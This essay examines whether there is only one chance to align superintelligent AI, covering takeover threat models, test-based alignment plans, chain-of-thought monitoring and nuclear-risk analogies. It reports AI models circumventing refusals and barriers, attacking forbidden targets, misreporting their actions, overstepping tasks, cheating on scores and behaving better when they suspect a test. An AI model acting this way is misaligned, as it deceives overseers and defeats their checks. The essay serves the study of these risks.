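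Carlsmith also distinguishes being in danger from needing skill to avoid disaster. A scientist might think the volcano experiment has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster when every way of doing it is in fact safe. Similarly, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model is *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. Scheming might not arise from ordinary training, and then the developer would avoid disaster without having solved anything. Carlsmith adds that going ahead with a real chance of disaster would still be extremely frightening.

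He places the critical try at the point when some AI system gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to disempower or kill all humans if it tried. Before that point, people are safe from a takeover whatever AI systems want, but afterward they are safe only if the system chooses not to use this ability. Developers may not notice when that happens, and there may be no clear moment, since each new system might be only somewhat more likely to succeed at a takeover than the last.

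Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage. He counts copies of a model that share the same goals as a single agent.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | How people might avoid it | What disaster would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single agent | That agent tries |
| Coordination | Several agents that are able to act together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from conspiring | All of them try, together |
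| Short-term correlation | Several agents that seek power at about the same time, with no shared plan | Hardest to avoid, since blocking communication is not enough | Enough of them happen to try within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents that seek power separately over a longer time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one | Enough of them try, and people fail to correct them in time |

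He thinks people should work to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage, and that this is possible in principle if power stays spread out. But other AI systems would probably do much of the restraining. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and overseeing an assistant whose work no person can follow may take another AI. The AI systems that protect people from other AI systems could then take over if they all joined forces.

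People could delay AIs gaining a coordination advantage by using tools that are not agents, relying on technology whose properties they can check, and denying AI agents private ways to communicate. Carlsmith expects these measures to be difficult against highly superintelligent agents. If development continues unabated, he thinks some group of AIs will probably gain that advantage eventually.

AI systems could rebel at around the same time without conspiring. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a better opportunity at once, or one system's rebellion could encourage others to join. If the attempts came six months apart instead of a few days apart, people would have much more time to deal with one before the next.

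Yudkowsky treats the critical try as something that the nature of superintelligence forces on people, whereas Carlsmith thinks it depends partly on how much power people hand over and how they distribute it. Yudkowsky does discuss the hope that several AIs would keep each other in check. He replies that people would still have only one chance, because everyone would be dead if this plan failed. That is correct, but it applies to any plan, including a good one. He also expects that superintelligences would bargain with one another and leave people out of the deal. If he is right, the plan would fail, but this claim needs much more argument than he gives it there.

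### Learning something and learning enough

Much of the dispute over "one chance" has been about what Yudkowsky meant. In 2022 Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of often treating this as if they could learn nothing beforehand.

Yudkowsky never wrote what Christiano's paraphrase attributes to him in *AGI Ruin*. He said there that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but much of the rest of the list is about why that information may not help. A commenter who checked in 2026 called the paraphrase a mild exaggeration and rated it "25% strawman".

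Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, had also criticised the phrase in 2022, saying it played down the importance of trial and error on tries that are not critical. For instance, AI systems may start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to study the problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where *Irretrievability* appeared, thought that such replies missed the point. Another commenter agreed. If Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by saying she is downplaying how useful it is to sell paintings. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky had always been asking whether people would learn *enough*.

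Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, agreed that the question was how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for dangerous ones, and said that the essay didn't answer it. The two sides disagree about how much will carry over, and examples from Mars and France can't show how much will for AI. Marks made a similar point when he restated his view. He thinks there will be critical tries, and that each level of AI ability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe. But he also thinks that work on weaker systems can lower that probability substantially, so a forecast that leaves out this work will be worse.

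Marks and Greenblatt seem to have the stronger argument. Some learning may not be enough, but the paintings example works only because Alice can look up the rent. Nobody knows how much understanding a safe superintelligence would take, or how much developers will have by then. So "not enough" is a forecast about alignment research, and people can accept everything Yudkowsky says about finality and still make a different forecast.

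In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, treated "first" as a matter of degree. Astronauts riding in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely are barely making a first try, while the first rocket to reach orbit was a first try in almost every respect. He thinks a dangerous AI will be much closer to the rocket. His rough estimate is that people would have about a two-thirds chance of success if there were just one critical try and they were only as overoptimistic as they usually are about their own projects.

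But Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because he thinks AI systems will build their own successors and each generation could go wrong. With two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 56 percent (1 − (2/3)²). If both tries would go well or badly for the same reason, the overall risk could stay near one third. Kokotajlo then factors in competitive pressure and the companies' secrecy, and estimates an 80 to 90 percent chance of failure on their present plans. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower, because governments might make rules that slow the race.

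The most useful part of his comment is probably where he explains how to avoid a first critical try. Very realistic tests make the real event less new, and layers of monitoring and backup make a failure less critical. Engineers routinely do both, but people disagree about whether engineers can do either well enough with a system that may understand what they are doing.

### Whether one chance means bad odds

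If an AI that could take over the world did so, nobody would be left to investigate and build a better one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore rules out trial and error, which LeCun relied on, for that failure. Trial and error would still work for every failure that people survive, including the July attack on Hugging Face. Even a serious alignment failure need not be a bid for power, and one commenter on *Irretrievability* thought the whole dispute depended on how often it would be. We can't infer how likely a takeover is from the fact that it would be final.

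People have sometimes got very hard things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which he says succeeded because NASA had practised at lower stakes until it had good reason to expect the real thing to work. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and came back, so only the last part of the journey was being tried for the first time.

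Yudkowsky would reply that the engineers also had a good idea to start from. He thinks careful engineers succeed on projects with only one chance mainly because they refuse the hopeless ones. If someone asked an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that makes people immortal, the engineer would say that science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like, so there would be nothing to test. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is that sort of project, and that people understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model.

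His conclusion relies on this argument about the odds. It is easier to dispute than the point about finality because it depends on how well people understand AI when the critical try comes, not only on how well they understand it now.

A good theory doesn't guarantee safety either. The Soviet engineers behind the Chernobyl reactor had a written account of why it should not explode. According to one commenter, at least two people had calculated that it could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities considered the remedy too expensive, so they told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control room didn't display a figure the operators needed to do so. The authorities made the change after the explosion in 1986. If that account is right, the accident did less to teach engineers about the reactor than to get the repair paid for. With AI, then, losing the chance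 to fail safely could take away some of people's motive to fix known problems as well as some of their knowledge.

A rehearsal also has to resemble the real event, and here AI may be harder than spaceflight. An AI might behave well because it suspects that it is being tested, which a rocket can't do. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars, which tells you little about whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. This is a good reason to distrust simple tests. Developers may have better ones, such as looking inside the model or tricking it into thinking that the stakes are real, though Yudkowsky would presumably doubt that those tests carry over to a much more capable system. The moon landing is therefore reassuring to the extent that weaker AI systems can serve as rehearsals for stronger ones.

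Yudkowsky's own example from the Second World War also shows that a single chance can be enough. Germany had one chance in May 1940 too, and its plan worked. A commenter who largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism pointed out that in every war both sides have one chance, and one of them often wins. The commenter thinks space probes are hard because real flight differs from the tests and the task itself is so difficult.

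Another commenter observed that a single contest can even help the weaker side. A team that wins 30 percent of its games against a stronger rival will win a best-of-five series only about 16 percent of the time, so it should prefer to play once. This offers little reassurance if a superintelligence would win almost every game, but it matters more if the first AI able to attempt a takeover is only a little stronger than the people and machines opposing it.

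An AI that rebels might also have only one chance, because people would try to shut it down or retrain it if it failed. One person replied that a superintelligence would no more need a second attempt than an adult needs a second game of chess against a baby. Others said that an AI could try again if nobody noticed the first attempt, and one guessed that it would get between ten and a thousand tries. A failed attempt could also still kill everyone, for example if the AI released a virus that left nobody alive to keep its machines running.

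The suggestion is most persuasive for systems near human ability, which make mistakes and can't reliably predict how people will react. If such a system tries to rebel and fails, developers can study what it did. But a commenter worried that a run of clumsy failures might instead convince people that rebellious AI is easy to beat, while later systems learned from the same failures.

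## Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones

Developers' mistakes with weak AI systems help them handle a dangerous system only if the lessons still apply. A training method that stopped one model from lying may not work on its successor, and a test that caught the older model lying may miss lies from the newer one.

### What good behaviour is worth

Yudkowsky argues that repaying ten dollars is weak evidence that a borrower would repay a billion, because a patient thief waiting for the billion would repay the ten dollars too.

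Suppose half of all borrowers are honest and always repay. If the dishonest half repay ten dollars 95 percent of the time, a borrower who repays has a 51 percent chance of being honest (1 ÷ 1.95), so the lender learns almost nothing. If the dishonest half are impulsive and repay only 20 percent of the time, the chance rises to 83 percent (1 ÷ 1.2). A borrower who doesn't repay is certainly dishonest.

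Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones depends largely on how often a misaligned system would misbehave while it was still too weak to win. Yudkowsky expects a system that reasons correctly to see that it can't win yet and to behave well until it can. If he is right, developers can learn a lot from bad behaviour in weak systems but very little from good behaviour.

He also imagines philosophers in a Greek city-state who watch a boy to judge whether he would make a trustworthy dictator. The boy knows that they are watching and that bigger people will punish him if he misbehaves, so he may only be pretending to be good. His brain will also have changed by the time he rules, so even a sincerely kind boy could grow into a cruel man. Developers who could detect every lie would still have to worry that a harmless model might become harmful with more training and ability.

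The worry about pretence applies only to a system that has its own aims, understands its situation and consistently restrains itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not restrain themselves. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour it sees in coding work to eagerness to finish the task and to models treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Such systems misbehave while they are weak, which gives developers many cases to study. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for future systems that can plan around their overseers than for most of the misconduct seen so far.

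### Catching misbehaviour while it is clumsy

Marks's point about early, clumsy deception helps only if deception stays clumsy long enough for developers to notice it, find its cause and check that they have fixed it.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan based on this idea. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Its author doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. Under the plan, developers would train a model, examine it with many different methods, look for the cause of any warning sign, undo as much of the training as necessary and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and look for the cause of any serious warning.

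The essay's hypothesis is that the process will probably reach a model that sets off no more warnings after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. No single test has to be reliable. If six tests each caught half of all dangerously misaligned models, and their mistakes were independent, only 1.6 percent of such models would pass all six (0.5⁶). But if a model could recognise all six as tests, the tests' mistakes would not be independent, and six tests might be little better than one.

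Some of the proposed tests look inside the model, which helps when a model might behave well only until it has more to gain by misbehaving. Anthropic tried such methods in an exercise under what it called relatively favourable conditions, and several revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests of its behaviour had missed.

The plan's author also acknowledges a weakness. Developers who retrain a model until it passes may be selecting for models that are good at passing. The severity of this problem depends on how common misalignment was to begin with. Suppose the tests pass every aligned model and miss one misaligned model in ten. If 10 percent of training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90 percent do, the figure is about 47 percent. A developer who has had to retrain many times has some reason to fear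 being closer to the second case. The author thinks developers with excellent tests of many kinds could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but that with two or three tests and bad luck, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure.

In the essay's favour, Anthropic had seen "essentially no naturally-occurring cases" of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is limited evidence, since nobody can count the cases that every test missed. In Anthropic's example of catching and correcting misalignment, partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and developers reduced the cheating, but did not eliminate it, by adjusting the training.

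The author intends the plan for systems about as capable as human experts. Once systems reason substantially better than people, the author expects existing alignment methods to work less well and thinks a system might evade tests in ways no human tester would have thought of. So even a developer's case for relying on trial and error does not cover superintelligence.

### Fixes that held on larger models

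In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner directly tested whether a fix found on one model works on a bigger one. They studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and power seeking, and for each one chose a small open model that showed the problem clearly. Five AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours reading earlier work, proposing training methods and trying them out. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents saw how the model scored on three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from the agents, barred them from copying a stronger model's answers, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

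For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents did not know about. The chosen methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for a single test, the result did not generalise, so testing for a failure in several ways seems to matter.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

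The original models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), so a model 4.7 times larger is still small by current standards. Chen and colleagues also retrained each larger model and then retested it. Their result is good evidence that a remedy found on a small model can work on a bigger one, but it does not justify skipping tests on the bigger one. Yudkowsky objects that no safe test exists for a system that could kill everyone.

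In *PRISM* (2026), researchers adjusted the internal activity of small models, without retraining them, so that the models committed fewer violations when using software tools. They then made the same adjustment to larger models. The fix carried over to two of the three, reducing violations by 7.65 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter model and by 35.15 points in a 70-billion-parameter one. Their procedure found no suitable setting for the third.

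*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares successive versions of Google's Gemma models by trying attacks developed against one version on the others, and reports that safety did not rise steadily from one generation to the next. The study ran only three trials per model, too few for any difference between two models to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

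### When the model may know it is a test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the test equipment. OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps of this kind, although it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It built two other tests only after Astra's training had ended.

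| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Mentioned being tested, in the same coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The top four rows seem to show trial and error working from one generation to the next. OpenAI saw a failure in one model, and the next model did better, even in situations that were not in its training.

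The last row makes those results harder to trust. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. A model that recognises a test may behave better because of it, like a borrower who knows the lender is watching. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every coding task in which either model mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious violations. The check is useful, but it can't rule out that a model suspected a test without saying so.

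Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined a nearly finished version of Astra over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

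Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know whether this affected its behavior. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result is much less alarming.

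The institute adds that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going outside their task. A model can therefore do real damage while mistaking a real environment for a test. Tests need to be realistic partly for this reason, and partly because a model that behaves well only when it identifies its situation as a test is of little use.

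These figures cover a few models and count only suspicion that a model wrote down. They can't show how a much more capable system would behave, but they do show that the difficulty in Yudkowsky's loan example arises in real tests. Developers can no longer take a good score at face value, and two models with the same score may deserve different amounts of trust.

### Reading the model's reasoning

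Apollo and OpenAI could measure test awareness because these models write out their reasoning as they work. This *chain of thought* lets people check a model's apparent intentions as well as its actions. In mid-2025, according to Gizmodo, researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring AI agents. OpenAI has also credited it with helping to reduce misbehaviour.

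Monitoring a model's reasoning became less useful with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over the content of its reasoning. Forkast reports scores for that control of 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. OpenAI also concedes that it would probably fail to notice if Astra secretly underperformed on a test.

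This is a fairly direct example of a safety method that worked on one generation and works less well on the next. It also bears on the plan in *Putting up Bumpers*, which argued that no early human-level system could plausibly evade every test. This was partly because, if trends in model design continued, such a system could not do much more reasoning internally than the models of 2025. OpenAI now finds that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing down any reasoning. The UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer Astra with written reasoning switched off, but one of the essay's reasons for confidence has weakened in little more than a year.

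OpenAI doesn't think monitoring the chain of thought has become worthless. Its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and it expects monitors that watch a model's actions to catch many highly destructive ones without seeing its reasoning. It also points to Astra's better conduct overall. Those reassurances depend partly on tests that have become harder to interpret because models can recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

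Some experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by the looped design OpenAI had used in Astra, because other companies might copy and extend it until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. If companies adopted one, this method might carry over for longer, so its survival depends on what companies agree to build as well as on how models change as they become more capable.

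### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous model on two safety tests, which OpenAI did not identify.

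The decision is good evidence for the approach in *Putting up Bumpers*. Internal tests found a fault before release, and the company gave up a planned launch because of it. The fault was the clumsy kind that Marks had in mind, since the testers could compare the model's account with what it had done.

But the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra evidently did not continue to the next model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks. The two changes may be related, because a model that keeps trying has more occasions to overstep its permissions, and Jain spoke of a trade-off in safety work. If so, training a model to be more useful can undo some of an earlier safety gain, and developers would have to retest for old faults in every generation.

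People learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty because it showed up in tests. A model that was dishonest only when it could get away with it would have passed those tests and might have gone on sale. We can therefore learn a lot from the episode about how OpenAI responds to faults it finds, but almost nothing about how many it misses.

### Using each model to align the next

*Putting up Bumpers* relies on help from AI to handle systems beyond human ability. By the time such systems exist, its author expects, developers will have human-level AI researchers that can do much of the safety work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks how alignment research can keep pace with rapidly improving models, and what people will do once models are smarter than they are. One way to study the second question is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, with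 the weaker model standing in for human overseers. Anthropic had AI agents work on this problem in 2026 and found that they outperformed human researchers.

In a test closer to the real situation, Chen and colleagues asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. On a combined measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 158. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the early Opus to an alignment score of 65 percent. The released version, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent.

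That result is encouraging for a small step, but the two models were almost equally capable, so it shows little about whether a weak system can align a much stronger one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, which matters because developers might align a model and then spend months making it more capable.

Lessons might carry further if each model aligned a slightly stronger successor, but every step would have to succeed. If each model had a 95 percent chance of aligning its successor properly, and one failure spoiled everything after it, ten steps would all succeed about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The real figure could be much higher if people caught failures between steps, or much lower if a misaligned model deliberately passed on its aims.

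In the experiments on small models, the AI agents doing the research sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and none of the 39 became a method they reported. Most of the cheating was crude, with agents rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The study's monitors caught these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent more determined to cheat might interfere with the scoring.

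They also explain which failures this kind of research may not fix. Some are new or rare, and if nobody has a test for a failure, the AI researcher has no score to improve. Others might appear only after days of work, so each experiment would take much longer and alignment would improve more slowly than capability. A system that behaved well until it could win would be an extreme case of both problems, because researchers would have no failure to measure until it was too late to run another experiment.

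## "We survived nuclear weapons"

Governments had to prevent a nuclear exchange without an earlier one to learn from, and so far they have. This makes nuclear weapons an obvious precedent for people who expect humanity to avoid an AI catastrophe, even though they accept that there might be no second try.

In his 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Bill Gates says the best reason to think people can manage AI is that "we have done it before". According to *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023), he pointed out that cars and nuclear weapons had both frightened the public before people found rules for living with them. He admitted that the nuclear nonproliferation regime, the treaties and inspections meant to stop more countries getting the bomb, "has its faults", but he credited it with preventing the all-out war his generation had feared.

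*The AI vibe shift*, an essay by Rohit Krishnan in Freethink, starts from a warning by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped develop the atomic bomb. He said in 1955 that the world was "dangerously small" for the explosives people would have by 1980. Since 1955 the world's population has roughly tripled, and deaths in wars involving states have fallen. Krishnan concludes that advanced technology "doesn't inevitably translate into catastrophe". He is right, but one escape from catastrophe is enough to show that, and someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent could agree with him.

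The economics writer Noah Smith mentions nuclear weapons for a similar reason. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) observes that people can argue that many technologies, including synthetic biology, social media and video games, could cause unforeseen catastrophe, and he thinks it would be a mistake for a species to stop inventing things out of fear. But surviving video games is very weak evidence that we can survive other technologies. Nuclear weapons are a more relevant precedent because their danger was real and on roughly the scale that people fear from AI.

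The nuclear comparison has considerable merit, but it assumes that people survived because they managed the weapons well. Governments that distrusted each other built tens of thousands of warheads, kept many of them ready to fire within minutes, and went through several severe crises without using one. Their leaders were no wiser than today's. If they could manage that, people can perhaps manage another frightening technology.

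### What eighty-one years can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. How much that proves depends on how likely the world would be to get through 81 years if the danger were high. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or 44 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk, along with the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years.

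| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |

The record of 81 years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent. By the usual standard of statistical significance, it rules out a constant yearly risk above about 3.6 percent, because a higher risk would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. But it is quite compatible with a yearly risk of 1 percent. That risk would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century, which few people would consider a managed danger.

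The record also cannot easily distinguish a small risk from a very small one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent are equally likely. After 81 years without nuclear war, she should favour the lower figure by about two to one, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 1 percent.

These figures make the simplifying assumption that every year is equally dangerous. A war between nuclear powers has been possible only since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, and counting from then, a span of 77 years, raises the 44 percent to 46. A bigger problem is that the danger is concentrated in crises. If most of the risk comes from a few weeks of crisis, a quiet year like 1997 is little evidence of how governments would behave in the next one, and the useful record is much shorter than 81 years.

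Nuclear weapons also still exist, so we have only survived them so far. The same is true of someone who has driven home drunk 81 times without crashing and plans to do it again tonight, and his record is not a good guide to road safety.

### Near misses and luck

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

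In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a research rocket that looked like a missile fired from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket had been launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

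Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to war. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London policy institute Chatham House, examines 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and finds that in several of them individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgment, sometimes against the rules. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who co-wrote the report, argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that people are overconfident about nuclear crises because they overlook how much depended on luck.

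The political scientist Scott Sagan had reached a similar view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), after searching for accidents in the records of the American nuclear forces. One night during the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The linked alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin rang the wrong signal, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan uses cases like this to argue that extra safety devices can create new ways for things to go wrong.

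Near misses can also be encouraging, since something stopped every one of them. If each of the 13 cases had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through them all would be 51 percent (0.95¹³). At 20 percent each, it would be about 5 percent. The 13 good outcomes therefore make it unlikely that most of the cases had a high chance of ending in nuclear use, but they are consistent with a risk that nobody should have tolerated.

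We learn more by asking what kept each close call from escalating. Petrov's decision not to report the satellite warning as real was partly the result of good design, because Soviet planners had put a person between the warning and any response. It was also partly luck, since another officer on that shift might have decided differently. The historical record doesn't show how much each contributed.

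### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Some people also distrust the record because, if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to examine it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was high or low.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, applies this thought to cosmic disasters. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, which seems to show that such disasters are extremely rare, but no species can observe anything except its own survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure how far this misleads people. ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

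In their example, a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it if it does. Among a thousand such worlds, the catastrophe would strike 500 and leave people alive in only 50 of those. Of the 550 worlds that still have people, 50, or about 9 percent, have the catastrophe in their past. People in the 550 worlds who took 9 percent as the probability of the catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

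The share of surviving worlds that have had a catastrophe is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ), and the risk is underestimated by a factor of P divided by that share. As Q falls towards zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Their paper is mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions, though it lists nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence. If we apply the formula to nuclear war and keep P at 50 percent, as the table does, the result depends only on Q.

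| Chance that humanity survives the catastrophe (Q) | Surviving worlds with a catastrophe in their past | How far survivors underestimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 times |
| 99% | 49.7% | 1.005 times |

In most accounts of nuclear war, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, many people survive, so Q is close to 1 and the bias almost disappears. A nuclear war would still leave far fewer people to ask the question. If it halved the population, one might put 50 percent into the formula in place of Q, and the risk would be underestimated by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for that would matter, but it wouldn't change the assessment of a technology from safe to deadly. People who say that much of humanity would survive a nuclear war therefore cannot also rely heavily on the argument that nobody would be left to notice.

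In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument even for events that would kill everyone. He denies that our inability to observe such an event in our past biases estimates of catastrophic risk. Survivors do see fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and on Thomas's view the two effects cancel out.

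In the discussion under Rose (2024), a forum post sharing Thomas's paper, a commenter called Trammell gave an example. Before looking at history, someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one half or one tenth. She then survives a year. Her chance of surviving was 50 percent under the higher risk and 90 percent under the lower, so her belief in the higher risk should fall from 50 percent to about 36 percent (0.25 ÷ 0.70). Philosophers' two main rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence both give that answer in this simple case. To stay at 50 percent, she would need a third rule that Trammell thinks nobody defends.

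Trammell compares this with rain. If it has never rained somewhere, a visitor would be wrong to put the chance of rain at zero, and for the same reason whether or not rain would kill him. He should start with a reasonable guess and lower it as the dry spell goes on.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that the two rules give slightly different answers if there are many inhabited planets. In his example with two planets, one rule gives 38.5 percent and the other 35.7 percent. He does not think the difference is ever large unless one makes strange assumptions about which observers to count.

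The critics seem to be right, at least about nuclear weapons. The 81 years count as evidence in the ordinary way, but the evidence is weak because 81 years is a short time in which to detect a risk of 1 percent a year. Explaining that weakness doesn't require a theory of observers.

### Which differences matter

Gates credits nonproliferation for the nuclear peace, and Krishnan suspects that growing wealth made war less attractive. Others credit *deterrence*, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Whichever explanation is right, a difference between AI and nuclear weapons weakens the precedent only if it would prevent something that helped keep the nuclear peace from working for AI.

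The ten differences that Yudkowsky and Soares list in *If Anyone Builds It* vary widely in how much they support the argument. The table pairs related ones.

| Difference from superintelligence | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons make no plans and are not smarter than people | Deterrence, and the human decision to fire |
| They do not copy themselves and are hard to make | The small number of owners |
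| They do not improve themselves, and companies are not multiplying them tenfold each year | The time governments have to adapt |
| Engineers understand the science and can roughly predict the power of a bomb | Warning of what a new device will do |
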